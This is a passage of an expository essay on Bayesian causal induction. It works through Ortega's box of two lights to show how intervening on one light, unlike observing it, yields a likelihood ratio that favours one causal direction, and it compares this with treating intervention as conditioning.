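# How intervening on a variable gives evidence between rival causal hypotheses

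## Two lights, two causal hypotheses and the terms needed to compare them

Causal induction is the step from particular events to general claims about what causes what. Pedro Ortega's *Bayesian Causal Induction* (2011) gives the example of someone who falls on a wet floor and concludes that riding a bicycle on ice would be dangerous. The conclusion rests on the judgement that the water caused the fall, rather than the reverse, and philosophers since Hume have asked what could justify such judgements. Statisticians face a similar problem when two opposite claims about causal direction predict exactly the same data, because observation alone then cannot favour either one. Setting one variable by hand and observing the other can provide evidence for one claim over the other.

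Ortega reduced the problem to a box with two light bulbs, one green and one red. A mechanism hidden inside controls the lights so that they are usually both on or both off. The box also has a switch with three positions. One position leaves the green light to the hidden mechanism. The other two override the mechanism and hold the green light on or off. The red light has no switch.

Ortega considers two competing hypotheses about the box. Under "green causes red", the mechanism first turns the green light on with probability 1/2, then makes the red light match it with probability 3/4. Under "red causes green", the lights swap roles and the probabilities stay the same. Ortega does not consider a third possibility, such as a hidden timer that drives both lights.

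### Weighing one hypothesis against another

Suppose a commuter keeps a diary for 100 mornings. It rains on 30 of them, the bus is late on 20, and both happen on 12. If we treat these frequencies as probabilities, the probability of rain is 0.3. The standard definition of the conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of both divided by the probability of B (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). So P(late | rain) is 12/30, or 0.4, while P(rain | late) is 12/20, or 0.6. The definition doesn't depend on which event causes the other, so we can calculate the probability of a cause given its effect as well as the probability of an effect given its cause.

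Hypotheses can have probabilities too, as degrees of belief. Suppose a woman wakes up sneezing in May, and the only possible causes are hay fever and a cold. Based on earlier years, she gives hay fever a probability of 1/4 and a cold 3/4, or odds of 1 to 3. These are her priors, the probabilities before the new evidence. She then notices that her eyes itch, which happens in 80% of bouts of hay fever and 10% of colds. Those two percentages are the likelihoods. Here, "likelihood" means only the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, not the probability of the hypothesis, although in everyday English the word can mean any probability.

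Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of number. In the odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, it reads

P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂)

or in words: posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For the sneezing woman the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1, which is 8, and 1/3 times 8 makes posterior odds of 8 to 3. Her posterior probability for hay fever, the one she should hold after taking the itching into account, is 8/11, or about 0.73.

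The likelihood ratio also gives a precise meaning to the phrase "evidence favours". According to the law of likelihood, evidence favours one hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable under the first than under the second, and the ratio measures how strongly. This does not depend on the priors, so evidence can favour a hypothesis that remains improbable. If the same woman wakes up sneezing in December, when she puts the odds of hay fever at 1 to 40, itchy eyes still favour hay fever by a factor of 8. But the posterior odds are only 1 to 5, so she most likely has a cold.

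Some writers think a statistician should report only the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls this view likelihoodism, names A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall among its main defenders, and notes that they limit it to cases where the likelihoods are completely objective. The box of lights suits them because Ortega stipulates the likelihoods. For most of what follows, a likelihoodist and a Bayesian can do the same calculations and disagree only about the priors.

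A likelihood ratio can also be close to 1, which matters for the lights. The sneezing that the woman noticed first is about equally probable under hay fever and a cold, so it is evidence that something is wrong but almost no evidence about which of the two she has.

### Arrows, joint distributions and factorizations

Causal hypotheses are usually drawn as arrows between variables. An arrow from one variable to another marks a direct cause, meaning that the value of the first makes some difference to the value of the second by a route that does not pass through any other variable in the drawing. In the *Causal Models* entry's example of a gas grill, the knob affects the gas level, the gas level affects the flame, and the flame affects how well the meat cooks. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the drawing includes. If it left out the gas level, the knob would be a direct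 cause of the flame. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, counts one variable as a cause of another whenever a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second, and allows no chain to lead back to its own start.

The probabilities come in through the joint distribution, which lists the probability of every combination of values. The commuter's diary has four combinations: rain with a late bus (0.12), rain with a punctual one (0.18), a late bus on a dry morning (0.08), and neither (0.62). With more variables the list grows fast, and a causal drawing offers a more compact way to write it, as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. This is a factorization. Mohan and Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Causal Inference*, write one out for a garden path, where the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain,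 either of these can wet the path, and a wet path is slippery:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

Each factor describes one mechanism. The last factor includes only wetness because no arrow runs directly from rain or the sprinkler to the footing. Leaving out those arrows implies that once the path is wet, the footing doesn't depend on which of them wetted it, and data could contradict this.

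With only two variables joined by an arrow, there is nothing to leave out, and the same probabilities fit an arrow in either direction. The probability of rain with a late bus is P(rain) × P(late | rain) = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which follows an arrow from rain to bus. It is also P(late) × P(rain | late) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which follows an arrow from bus to rain. We rule out late buses causing rain because of what we know about weather and buses, which isn't in the diary's four numbers.

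Ortega's two hypotheses are in the same position, except that nobody has any background knowledge about the box. Multiplying along each arrow gives:

| Lights | "Green causes red": P(green) × P(red given green) | "Red causes green": P(red) × P(green given red) |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |
| Green on, red off | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| Green off, red on | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
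| Both off | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |

The two columns agree in every row, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the undisturbed lights do. A longer record does not help, because the probability of a thousand independent readings under each hypothesis is the product of a thousand entries from its column, and the two products are equal. Hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they fit exactly the same joint distributions, so that observation alone cannot separate them.

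This result does not depend on the symmetry of Ortega's numbers. Any joint distribution that comes from an arrow running from green to red can be reproduced exactly by a hypothesis with the arrow reversed, using the probability that red is on and the probability of green given each state of red, both calculated from that distribution. Ortega chose numbers that make the two hypotheses match in this way. If he had paired "green causes red" at a matching rate of 3/4 with "red causes green" at a rate of 9/10, observation alone would eventually have distinguished them, but only because the rates differed. The direction of the arrow would not have helped, since a defender of the losing direction could adopt the winning rate and fit the data equally well. Statisticians therefore also apply the idea to the drawings without numbers, and call green → red and red → green Markov equivalent because any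 joint distribution that one drawing can fit, the other can fit as well.

### Observing and intervening

Observing a variable means recording its value while the system runs undisturbed. Intervening on it means setting its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In Pearl's notation, P(red on | green on) is the probability that the red light is on given that someone sees the green light on, and P(red on | do(green on)) is the probability that the red light is on given that someone has switched the green light on. Ortega writes the second probability with a hat over the letter for the green light, another of Pearl's conventions.

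The garden path shows how the two can differ. Suppose a timer runs the sprinkler on 80% of days in the dry half of the year and 20% in the rainy half. A visitor who sees the sprinkler off should raise the probability of the rainy half from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of rain with it. Turning the sprinkler off by hand gives no evidence about the season, so a visitor who does that should keep the probability at 0.5. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) draws the same contrast with clouds in place of the season. The intervention deletes the factor P(sprinkler | season) from the factorization, sets the sprinkler to "off" in the other factors, and leaves them otherwise unchanged. In the drawing, it removes the arrows into the sprinkler but keeps the arrows out of it, so turning the sprinkler off may still make the path drier.

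Intervening on a variable can therefore change its effects but not its causes, whereas observing it can give evidence about both. *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) gives an example similar to the lights. Smoking is correlated with the colour of people's teeth, so someone who knows either can make a fair guess at the other. But whitening a smoker's teeth does not change the habit, while forcing a non-smoker to smoke would stain their teeth.

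All this assumes a clean intervention, meaning one that fixes its target fully and affects everything else only through that target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses conditions of this sort proposed by the philosopher James Woodward, and its examples show why he needs them. In one, a doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover faster because being treated cheers them up. The doctor's act affected recovery by a route that bypassed the drug. In another, an experimenter sets the needle of a barometer by hand, but first checks the true air pressure and sets the needle to match. Storms will still follow low readings, although the needle has no influence on the weather. For Ortega's box, the switch must override the hidden mechanism completely and must not leak current into the red bulb, and whoever flips it must not base that choice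 on anything else that affects the red light. Any outside process with the right causal properties would also do, even if no person is involved.

Observational equivalence is not confined to pairs of variables, and the same entry has a case with three, written as equations. With numbers put in for its letters, suppose that fertiliser X affects leaf growth Y, and that both affect the harvest Z:

Y = 2X + U
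Z = X + 3Y + V

U and V stand for everything unmeasured. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W is 3U + V. Read causally, this new equation has fertiliser acting on the harvest with no help from the leaves. It fits every measurement of X, Y and Z exactly as well as the one it replaced. Now let a gardener intervene to make leaf growth one unit greater. On the original equations the harvest rises by 3 units, and on the rewritten ones it does not move. (The rewritten version does carry a cost, since U now turns up in the unmeasured part of both Y and Z, and a sceptic could fairly ask what it is.)

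### Where the ideas come from

In a 1966 paper on regression, the statistician George Box wrote that anyone who wants to know the result of interfering with a system will "have to interfere with it (not just passively observe it)" (quoted in Today in Science History's *George E.P. Box Quotes*). Ortega credits Box with another version, about having to kick the system, and pairs it with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". The mathematics of interference came later, chiefly from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), and from Pearl. Ortega (2014), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, traces Pearl's account of interventions back to their work and to Herbert Simon. Shafer (1996), in *The Art of Causal Conjecture*, built a theory of causality on probability trees, branching diagrams in which each node settles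 one variable, in causal order, and each branch has a probability. Shafer did not define interventions on his trees. Ortega did so in the 2011 paper, written for a NIPS workshop on philosophy and machine learning, because the direction of the arrow is itself uncertain and a single drawing with fixed arrows cannot represent that uncertainty. In a tree, the first branching can settle which hypothesis is true, after which green comes before red on one side and red before green on the other. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020), with Ortega among its authors, supplied general procedures for conditioning and intervening on such trees. *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022) still found very little use of them, probably because a tree, unlike a drawing with arrows, does not show at a glance which variables are independent. This hardly matters with two lights,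 where the whole tree has eight endpoints.

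## What observing the lights and switching one on do to the two hypotheses

We give each hypothesis about the box a prior of 1/2 and put both into one tree. The tree branches first on the hypothesis and then on the lights in causal order, with the probabilities already given. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its endpoint, so "green causes red, green on, red on" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16. The endpoint with both lights on under "red causes green" also has probability 3/16.

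The tree follows the causal order, which may differ from the order in which someone learns things. Ortega points out that someone may read the red light before the green one even if green causes red. No one can observe the first branching, so a learner has to infer it from the lights.

### Seeing both lights on

Suppose someone leaves the switch alone, looks at the box and sees both lights on. Only two endpoints fit, one under each hypothesis. The posterior of "green causes red" is its share of their total probability:

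P(green causes red | green on, red on) = (3/16) / (3/16 + 3/16) = 1/2

This posterior equals the prior. The same is true for the other three outcomes and for any number of further readings, because the likelihood ratio is always 1.

This relies on Ortega fixing the probabilities in advance. A learner who had to estimate them from the readings could come to prefer one direction without noticing. Suppose the learner starts with uniform, independent priors over the unknown probabilities. For green → red, these are the probability that green is on and the probability that red is on given each state of green. For red → green, the colours swap. The box first shows both lights on, then green on and red off.

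With a uniform prior, the probability of "on" is 1/2 at the first reading and 2/3 at the second if the first was "on". Under green → red, the two green "on" readings have probability 1/2 × 2/3, and red being on and then off while green is on has probability 1/2 × 1/3. The product is 1/18. Under red → green, the red readings have probability 1/2 × 1/3. Green was on once with red on and once with red off, so the green readings have probability 1/2 × 1/2, and the product is 1/24. Two observations without any intervention therefore seem to favour green → red by a factor of 4/3.

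That result came from the priors, because a prior that is uniform over the probabilities along one arrow is not uniform over the probabilities along the reverse arrow. A learner who spreads belief evenly over all the joint distributions of the two lights gets 1/20 under both hypotheses. Such priors have a property that *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) calls likelihood equivalence, which means that no set of observations favours one of two equivalent structures over the other. This property follows from the definitions when the arrows stand only for claims about independence, but when they stand for causes it is an assumption, which the paper describes as reasonable in many domains.

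### Switching the green light on

Now someone turns the switch to hold the green light on. To represent this, Ortega replaces each node in the tree that determines the green light's state with one where "on" has probability 1. There is one such node on the "green causes red" side and two on the "red causes green" side, where green comes after red and so needs one node for red on and another for red off. The rest of the tree stays the same.

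The four outcomes now have these probabilities:

| Lights | Undisturbed, under either hypothesis | After do(green on), if green causes red | After do(green on), if red causes green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Green on, red off | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Green off, red on | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both off | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |

If we only observe the lights, both hypotheses predict the same frequencies. Their predictions differ once we switch green on. If green causes red, red will be on three times out of four. If red causes green, switching green on doesn't affect red, which will still be on half the time.

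The table reuses the numbers 3/4 and 1/2 from the undisturbed box, which requires an assumption. *Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012) states it in general form: each factor in a causal factorization represents an autonomous process, whose random variation is independent of the variation in all the others. For the box, this means that the mechanism behind the red light depends on whether green is on, not on how it came to be on. If the red bulb's wiring could detect the position of the switch, we could not use the undisturbed readings to predict what red does after we switch green on.

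The intervention must also directly affect only the variable being set. Heckerman (2013), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, gives the example of a car battery. Pouring its fluid on the ground counts as setting the battery to "bad", but blowing up the car does not, because that also empties the fuel tank. So the experimenter must already know what the switch does and doesn't directly affect before using it to learn more about the box's causal structure. Ortega uses Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" to make this point.

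### Which factor each hypothesis loses

Why should two hypotheses that agree about everything in the undisturbed box disagree as soon as someone forces one light on? The reason is in the factorizations. For both lights on, they are:

"Green causes red": P(green on) × P(red on | green on) = 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8

"Red causes green": P(red on) × P(green on | red on) = 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8

Each line contains one factor for the green light and one for the red. Forcing green on removes green's factor, since the mechanism it described no longer determines whether green is on. The removed factor is P(green on) = 1/2 under "green causes red" and P(green on | red on) = 3/4 under "red causes green". Both products were 3/8, so removing these unequal factors leaves 3/4 for "green causes red" and 1/2 for "red causes green".

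The same thing happens in the row with green on and red off, with the advantage reversed:

| Outcome | Hypothesis | Product before | Green's factor, removed | Red's factor, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | Green causes red | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Both on | Red causes green | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Green on, red off | Green causes red | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Green on, red off | Red causes green | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

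*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013), which repeats Ortega's calculation for a box with a switch on each light, says the intervention introduced a "statistical asymmetry" between the hypotheses. The probabilities of the outcomes did differ only after the intervention, but the factors already differed before it, and multiplying them together hid the difference. Ortega's choice of numbers makes the difference even harder to see, because both lines contain a 1/2 and a 3/4 and differ only in which of the two belongs to green.

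The effect is easier to see in the commuter's diary, where the numbers are less symmetrical. The probability of rain with a late bus, 0.12, was 0.3 × 0.4 along an arrow from rain to bus and 0.2 × 0.6 along the reverse arrow. Suppose the depot manager chooses some mornings by lot and holds the bus back on those. If rain makes buses late, the intervention removes the factor P(late | rain), which is 0.4, and leaves P(rain), which is 0.3. If late buses make it rain, the intervention removes P(late), which is 0.2, and leaves P(rain | late), which is 0.6. It would then rain on 60% of the mornings when the manager held the bus back, twice the usual rate.

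On Ortega's tree, a factor of 1 replaces the removed one, because the switch makes green certain to be on. Other replacements also work, as long as they are the same under both hypotheses. In *Bayesian sample size determination for causal discovery*, Castelletti and Consonni (2022) let the experimenter draw the forced value from any outside probability distribution, which then replaces the missing factor. If a coin toss decides whether the switch holds green on or off, each hypothesis gets a factor of 1/2 for green, and these factors cancel when we compare likelihoods. Ortega likewise says that any randomizing device could replace the switch, provided that it picks green's state independently of everything that comes before green in the causal order, and connects this with the randomized controlled trials of the statistician R. A. Fisher.

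### The posterior when red is on, and when it is off

The 2013 paper gives a four-step procedure for calculations like this. The steps below apply it to the probability that green causes red, given do(green on) and red on.

1. Write the posterior in terms of joint probabilities, one for each hypothesis.
2. Factorize each joint probability in the causal order of its own hypothesis.
3. Where the forced light stands behind the bar of a conditional probability, treat it like any other known value. So P(red on | do(green on)) under "green causes red" becomes P(red on | green on), which is 3/4.
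4. Where the forced light stands in front of the bar, replace the whole factor with 1 for the value forced and 0 for any other.

With the priors of 1/2 put back in, the result is

P(green causes red | do(green on), red on) = (1/2 × 1 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 1 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1) = (3/8) / (5/8) = 3/5

If the red light is off, 1/4 replaces 3/4 and the posterior is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3. The odds form of Bayes' rule takes less arithmetic. The prior odds are 1 to 1. If the red light is on, the likelihood ratio is (3/4) / (1/2) = 3/2, so the posterior odds are 3 to 2. If it is off, the ratio is (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2, so the posterior odds are 1 to 2.

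Since 3/5 is greater than 1/2, the evidence favours "green causes red". If the red light had been off, the evidence would have favoured "red causes green", since 1/3 is less than 1/2.

One trial gives modest evidence, and a learner who assigns 3/5 to "green causes red" would be unwise to bet much on it. Repeated trials give stronger evidence. Before looking at the red light, the learner assigns a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8 to red being on and 3/8 to red being off. Red on is the more likely result, and it favours "green causes red", which may seem to be a reason to raise that hypothesis's probability before running the experiment.

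The answer is that the less likely result would lower it by more. Red on raises the probability by 1/10, from 1/2 to 3/5. Red off lowers it by 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3. Weighted by their own probabilities, the two posteriors average to the prior:

5/8 × 3/5 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2

LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the general rule that a high probability of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low probability of strong evidence in the other. The rule follows from probability theory alone, and it can be used to check calculations like these. If the two posteriors had averaged to anything other than 1/2, the calculation would contain a mistake.

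If the same learner had only seen green on, it would predict red with probability 3/4 rather than 5/8, because red has probability 3/4 under both hypotheses. After the learner forces green on, the probability of red is 3/4 under one hypothesis and 1/2 under the other, so the learner averages the two to get 5/8.

### Before anyone reads the red light

All of this evidence comes from the red light. Suppose someone turns the switch to "on" while a cloth covers the red bulb. Green is then on with probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 1/2. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* explains this in terms of surprise. A decision-maker can learn from an observation because it might have turned out otherwise, but whoever sets the switch to "on" already knows that green will be on.

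Seeing the green light come on by itself is no better as evidence about direction, since both hypotheses give it a probability of 1/2.

Ortega later published tree algorithms with colleagues at DeepMind. In these algorithms, conditioning on an observation can change the probabilities of earlier branchings, while an intervention changes only what comes after the point where it acts. The branching between the two hypotheses comes before both lights, so turning the switch cannot change the probabilities of the hypotheses, but observing the red light afterwards can.

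The order of the two steps matters. Forcing the green light on and then seeing that the red light is on gives a posterior of 3/5. Suppose instead that someone sees that red is on, then forces green on, and never looks at red again. In the undisturbed box, red is on with probability 1/2 under either hypothesis, so seeing it on gives no evidence. Forcing green on afterwards adds none, because it can't affect a reading already taken, and the posterior stays at 1/2. The DeepMind group gives an example of a tree with three variables in which an event has probability 5/8 if the intervention comes first and 3/5 if the observation does.

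### The likelihood ratio for any pair of lights

Nothing in the removed-factor argument depends on Ortega's numbers. Take any joint distribution for the two lights and let both hypotheses fit it exactly. After do(green on), "green causes red" gives red on a probability of P(red on | green on), because red still responds to green in the usual way. "Red causes green" gives it P(red on), because red takes no notice of green. The likelihood ratio for "green causes red" against "red causes green" is therefore

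P(red on | green on) / P(red on)

If the red light is off, "red off" replaces "red on" in both places. Both probabilities are for the undisturbed box, so a long record of undisturbed readings is what someone needs to work out how much evidence an intervention would give, even though the record can't help them choose between the hypotheses.

Multiplying the top and bottom by P(green on) gives another way to write the ratio:

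P(green on, red on) / (P(green on) × P(red on))

This ratio is how many times more often the two lights are on together than they would be if each went on and off independently at its usual rate. For Ortega's box it is 3/8 over 1/4, or 3/2 as before. For the commuter, with rain and a late bus in place of the two lights, it is 0.12 over 0.06, or 2. If the manager holds the bus back and it rains, the evidence favours the hypothesis that the late bus causes the rain by a factor of 2. That hypothesis remains improbable, because anyone's prior odds against it are far longer than 2 to 1. A dry morning would favour the ordinary view by 7 to 4.

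Written this way, the ratio has the same form for both lights. If the box also has a switch for red, forcing red on and then seeing green on gives the same ratio of 3/2, but in favour of "red causes green". Seeing both lights on can therefore be evidence for either hypothesis, depending on which light somebody switched on.

The argument would still hold if the lights tended to disagree. Suppose each light is on half the time and they match only a quarter of the time. Forcing green on and finding red off then favours "green causes red" by a factor of 3/2, and finding red on counts against it. In general, the evidence favours the forced light as the cause if the other light does what it usually does when the forced light is in that state.

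The ratio equals 1 when P(red on | green on) equals P(red on), so the lights are independent. Forcing green on then gives no evidence about direction, because red comes on at its usual rate under both hypotheses. Little is left to find out in that case, since an arrow between independent lights would represent no influence. If a variable has more than two values, the ratio can equal 1 for one result and not for others. For example, suppose a red bulb can be off, dim or bright, and is dim a third of the time whether or not green is on, but is bright more often when green is on. After do(green on), a dim bulb is no evidence either way, and a bright one favours "green causes red".

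Castelletti and Consonni derive the corresponding result for graphs with many variables whose probabilities are unknown. They compare two graphs that are identical except for the direction of one arrow. After an intervention on the variable at one end of that arrow, nearly all the factors are the same under both graphs and cancel. With the lights' names in place of their letters, what remains is

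P(red readings) / P(red readings | green readings)

Here each probability is an average over the possible values of the unknown parameters. This is the ratio in favour of red → green, so it is the inverse of the earlier ratio. They conclude that finding the direction of the arrow amounts to testing for independence after the intervention. If the red readings are independent of the values forced on green, the arrow runs from red to green, and if they depend on those values, it runs from green to red.

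That test needs an experimenter who forces green on in some trials and off in others, to see whether red varies with it. An experimenter who only forces green on needs to know red's usual rate for comparison. On Ortega's box, forcing green off is just as informative as forcing it on. After do(green off), red is off with probability 3/4 if green causes red and 1/2 if red causes green, so the likelihood ratio is again 3/2.

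### Recording a forced light as an observation

Suppose one person turns the switch and another records whether each light is on, but not whether the switch was used. If green is forced on and red is on, the entry reads "green on, red on", just like an entry made the day before, when nobody touched the box. The analyst will give both entries a probability of 3/8 under each hypothesis, and so leave the probability of each hypothesis at 1/2. If red had been off, the analyst would have compared 1/8 with 1/8 and also stayed at 1/2. The experiment's evidence is lost in the analysis, and more trials would not help, because the analyst would treat each new entry the same way.

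Pooling forced and undisturbed readings can also distort the estimated probabilities. Suppose red causes green, and the notebook holds 200 undisturbed readings and 100 with green forced on. In a typical run, green is on in 100 of the undisturbed readings, and red is on in 75 of those. Red is on in 50 of the forced readings, its usual rate. An analyst who pools everything finds red on in 125 of the 200 readings with green on, and estimates P(red on | green on) at 5/8, when the true figure for the undisturbed box is 3/4. If green causes red instead, pooling doesn't distort that estimate, but it inflates the rate at which green seems to come on by itself from 100 in 200 to 200 in 300.

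Adding a third column to the notebook fixes this. Heckerman does the equivalent in a formal model by pairing each variable with a "set decision", which is a choice between setting the variable to one of its values and "do nothing". For the green light, the possible entries are set on, set off and do nothing, which are also the three positions of the switch on Ortega's box.

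## Whether an intervention needs more than Bayes' rule

A notebook with a column for the switch records whether anyone set the green light, but an analyst still has to decide how to use that entry. Ortega first changes the probabilities on the tree and then applies Bayes' rule, so intervening is a separate operation from conditioning on an observation. Several philosophers and statisticians think conditioning is enough if the analyst conditions on all the evidence, including the fact that someone set the light. The two methods give the same posterior for Ortega's box, but they differ in what they can represent. Both rely on causal assumptions that readings from the undisturbed box cannot justify.

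### Seeing and doing on a probability tree

*Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, by Genewein, Ortega and colleagues, presents the two operations as separate algorithms, "see" and "do". Both begin by finding the nodes where the event becomes true or false. For "green is on", these are the nodes that determine green's state, and they lie deeper in the tree under "red causes green" than under "green causes red".

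"See" discards the paths on which the event is false and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. It works back to the root, resetting the probabilities at each branching in proportion to the probability left on each branch.

"Do" changes only the branchings where the next step could make the event false. At each of these, it deletes the branches that make the event false and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1.

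We can apply both "See" and "Do" to "green is on" in the tree for the lights. Under "green causes red", both make green certain and leave red with a probability of 3/4. Under "red causes green", red's branching comes first. "See" raises the probability that red is on from 1/2 to 3/4, because if green came on by itself, red probably caused it. "Do" leaves that probability at 1/2. The two hypotheses remain equally probable in both cases. On this tree, seeing and doing therefore differ only in the probability of red under "red causes green", and this difference makes red's state informative about the hypotheses after an intervention.

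"Do" can also be applied to events that involve several variables, such as "the two lights match". The algorithm then alters the branching for whichever light comes last in the tree, which is red under "green causes red" and green under "red causes green". Genewein and colleagues describe such an intervention as a recipe that depends on the context. To follow this recipe on the real box, an experimenter would already have to know which hypothesis is true in order to know which light to touch, so the algorithm covers more interventions than an experimenter can perform.

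### Why the order of seeing and doing matters

The order of two observations does not affect the result, nor does the order of two interventions, but swapping an observation with an intervention can change it. In the DeepMind group's example, a variable X determines whether Y comes before Z in the causal order (X is 0) or Z comes before Y (X is 1). The probability that X is 0 is 5/8 if someone sets Y to 1 and then sees that Z is 0, but 3/5 if they see Z before setting Y.

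Many sets of branch probabilities produce this pair of answers. In a simple one, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If X is 0, then Y is 1 with probability 1/2, and Z is 0 with probability 1/2 when Y is 1 and 2/5 when Y is 0. If X is 1, then Z is 0 with probability 3/10, whatever value Y later takes.

If someone sets Y to 1 first, Z is 0 with probability 1/2 if X is 0 and 3/10 if X is 1. The posterior probability that X is 0 is (1/2) / (1/2 + 3/10) = 5/8. If someone reads Z first, Y is undisturbed, so the probability of Z being 0 when X is 0 is the average of 1/2 and 2/5, which is 9/20. The posterior is (9/20) / (9/20 + 6/20) = 3/5, and setting Y afterwards can't change it, because X comes earlier in the tree.

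The example shows that "Y is 1" is too incomplete a description to condition on, not that conditioning fails. The order in which a Bayesian learns two facts never affects the posterior, but the two calculations use different facts. In the first, Z was 0 after somebody had set Y, while in the second, Z was 0 when nobody had touched Y. Someone who learned about either experiment from a letter could read its sentences in any order and get the same answer. The order in which the events happened does matter, and a full description of them includes it.

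### Conditioning on the fact that somebody set the light

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), made a similar point about a dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how probable good outcomes are given the act, while causal decision theorists judge it by what it would bring about. The two disagree about cases where an act is a sign of an outcome but doesn't cause it. Glymour and Meek argued that much of the debate is misplaced because it depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action taken to bring it about.

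In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber draws the general conclusion stated in the title and appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which requires people to condition on everything they have learned. Someone who turns the switch has learned both that the green light is on and that somebody turned it on. On this view, an analyst who conditions only on "green is on" leaves out the second fact.

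To try this on the box, we add a variable for the switch. Suppose the experimenter sets green on in one trial out of five and otherwise leaves it alone, whichever hypothesis is true. For each hypothesis we multiply the prior, the probability that the experimenter sets green on, and the probabilities of the two lights in causal order:

"Green causes red": 1/2 × 1/5 × 1 × 3/4 = 3/40

"Red causes green": 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1 = 2/40

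The posterior probability that green causes red is 3/40 divided by 5/40, or 3/5, as before. The factor of 1/5 is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels.

The factor doesn't cancel if the experimenter's decision depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose the experimenter has glimpsed the wiring, and sets green on in one trial out of five if green causes red but in three out of five if red causes green. The two products are now 3/40 and 6/40, and the posterior falls to 1/3. The use of the switch is now evidence too, and it outweighs the evidence from the red light. "Do" can't represent this evidence, because it gives the forced value a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. The two methods therefore agree only if the decision to intervene doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true.

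Conditioning in the larger model also works when it is uncertain whether anyone intervened. Suppose an assistant comes back to find both lights on, and knows only that the experimenter sets green to on one time in five and never sets it to off. If green causes red, the probability of finding both lights on is 1/5 × 3/4 + 4/5 × 3/8 = 9/20. If red causes green, it is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 3/8 = 8/20. The assistant's posterior for "green causes red" is 9/17, or about 0.53, which is between the 1/2 for an undisturbed box and the 3/5 for a known intervention.

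Philip Dawid also adds a variable for the switch, but gives it no probability. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) gives this variable, the regime indicator, the status of a parameter. The indicator specifies whether the system is running undisturbed or under a particular intervention, and every probability for the other variables is conditional on its value. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), Dawid says that this approach needs only a very small extension of standard statistical methods. For the box, an analyst would list three regimes, look up the distribution for "set on" under each hypothesis, and compare 3/4 with 1/2. Since the indicator has no probability, turning the switch can't itself count as evidence. This is appropriate if the experimenter decided by tossing a coin, but it would mislead the analyst if the experimenter had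 glimpsed the wiring.

Where does the 1/2 for "red causes green" come from? It expresses the claim that red takes no notice of a green light that somebody has set, and no reading from the undisturbed box can establish that. Huber's own formula shows where the claim enters. He assumes that hidden background conditions fix the value of every variable. Under "red causes green", these conditions are whether the mechanism turns red on and whether green then matches it:

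| Background conditions | Probability | Green if undisturbed | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on, green matches | 3/8 | On | On |
| Red on, green doesn't match | 1/8 | Off | On |
| Red off, green matches | 3/8 | Off | Off |
| Red off, green doesn't match | 1/8 | On | Off |

If we see that green is on, only the first and last rows remain possible, so red is on with probability 3/4. If somebody sets green on, all four rows keep their probabilities, so red is on with probability 1/2. Huber counts the intervention as conditioning too. In each row he conditions on green being on and on the background staying as it is, then averages over the rows.

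Huber concludes that causal inference is possible without specifying a causal model, beyond deciding which variables count as background. This is hard to accept in the case of the lights. In the two middle rows, the undisturbed box would have green off, so its probabilities don't determine what red does if green is on anyway. Only a causal model can fill in those rows. Huber notes that such conditional probabilities can be undefined and assumes that the usual precautions will deal with them. In a companion paper, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, he removes the gap by giving positive probability to possible worlds in which a variable violates its own equation. He also grants that without causal assumptions, the distinction between being true and being made true disappears.

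Bayes' rule is enough for the update, but it doesn't supply the likelihoods. Ortega's operation derives them from the undisturbed probabilities and a causal order. Someone who prefers to condition in a larger model needs the same likelihoods and will usually derive them the same way.

### Whether a graph can represent a hypothesis about its own arrows

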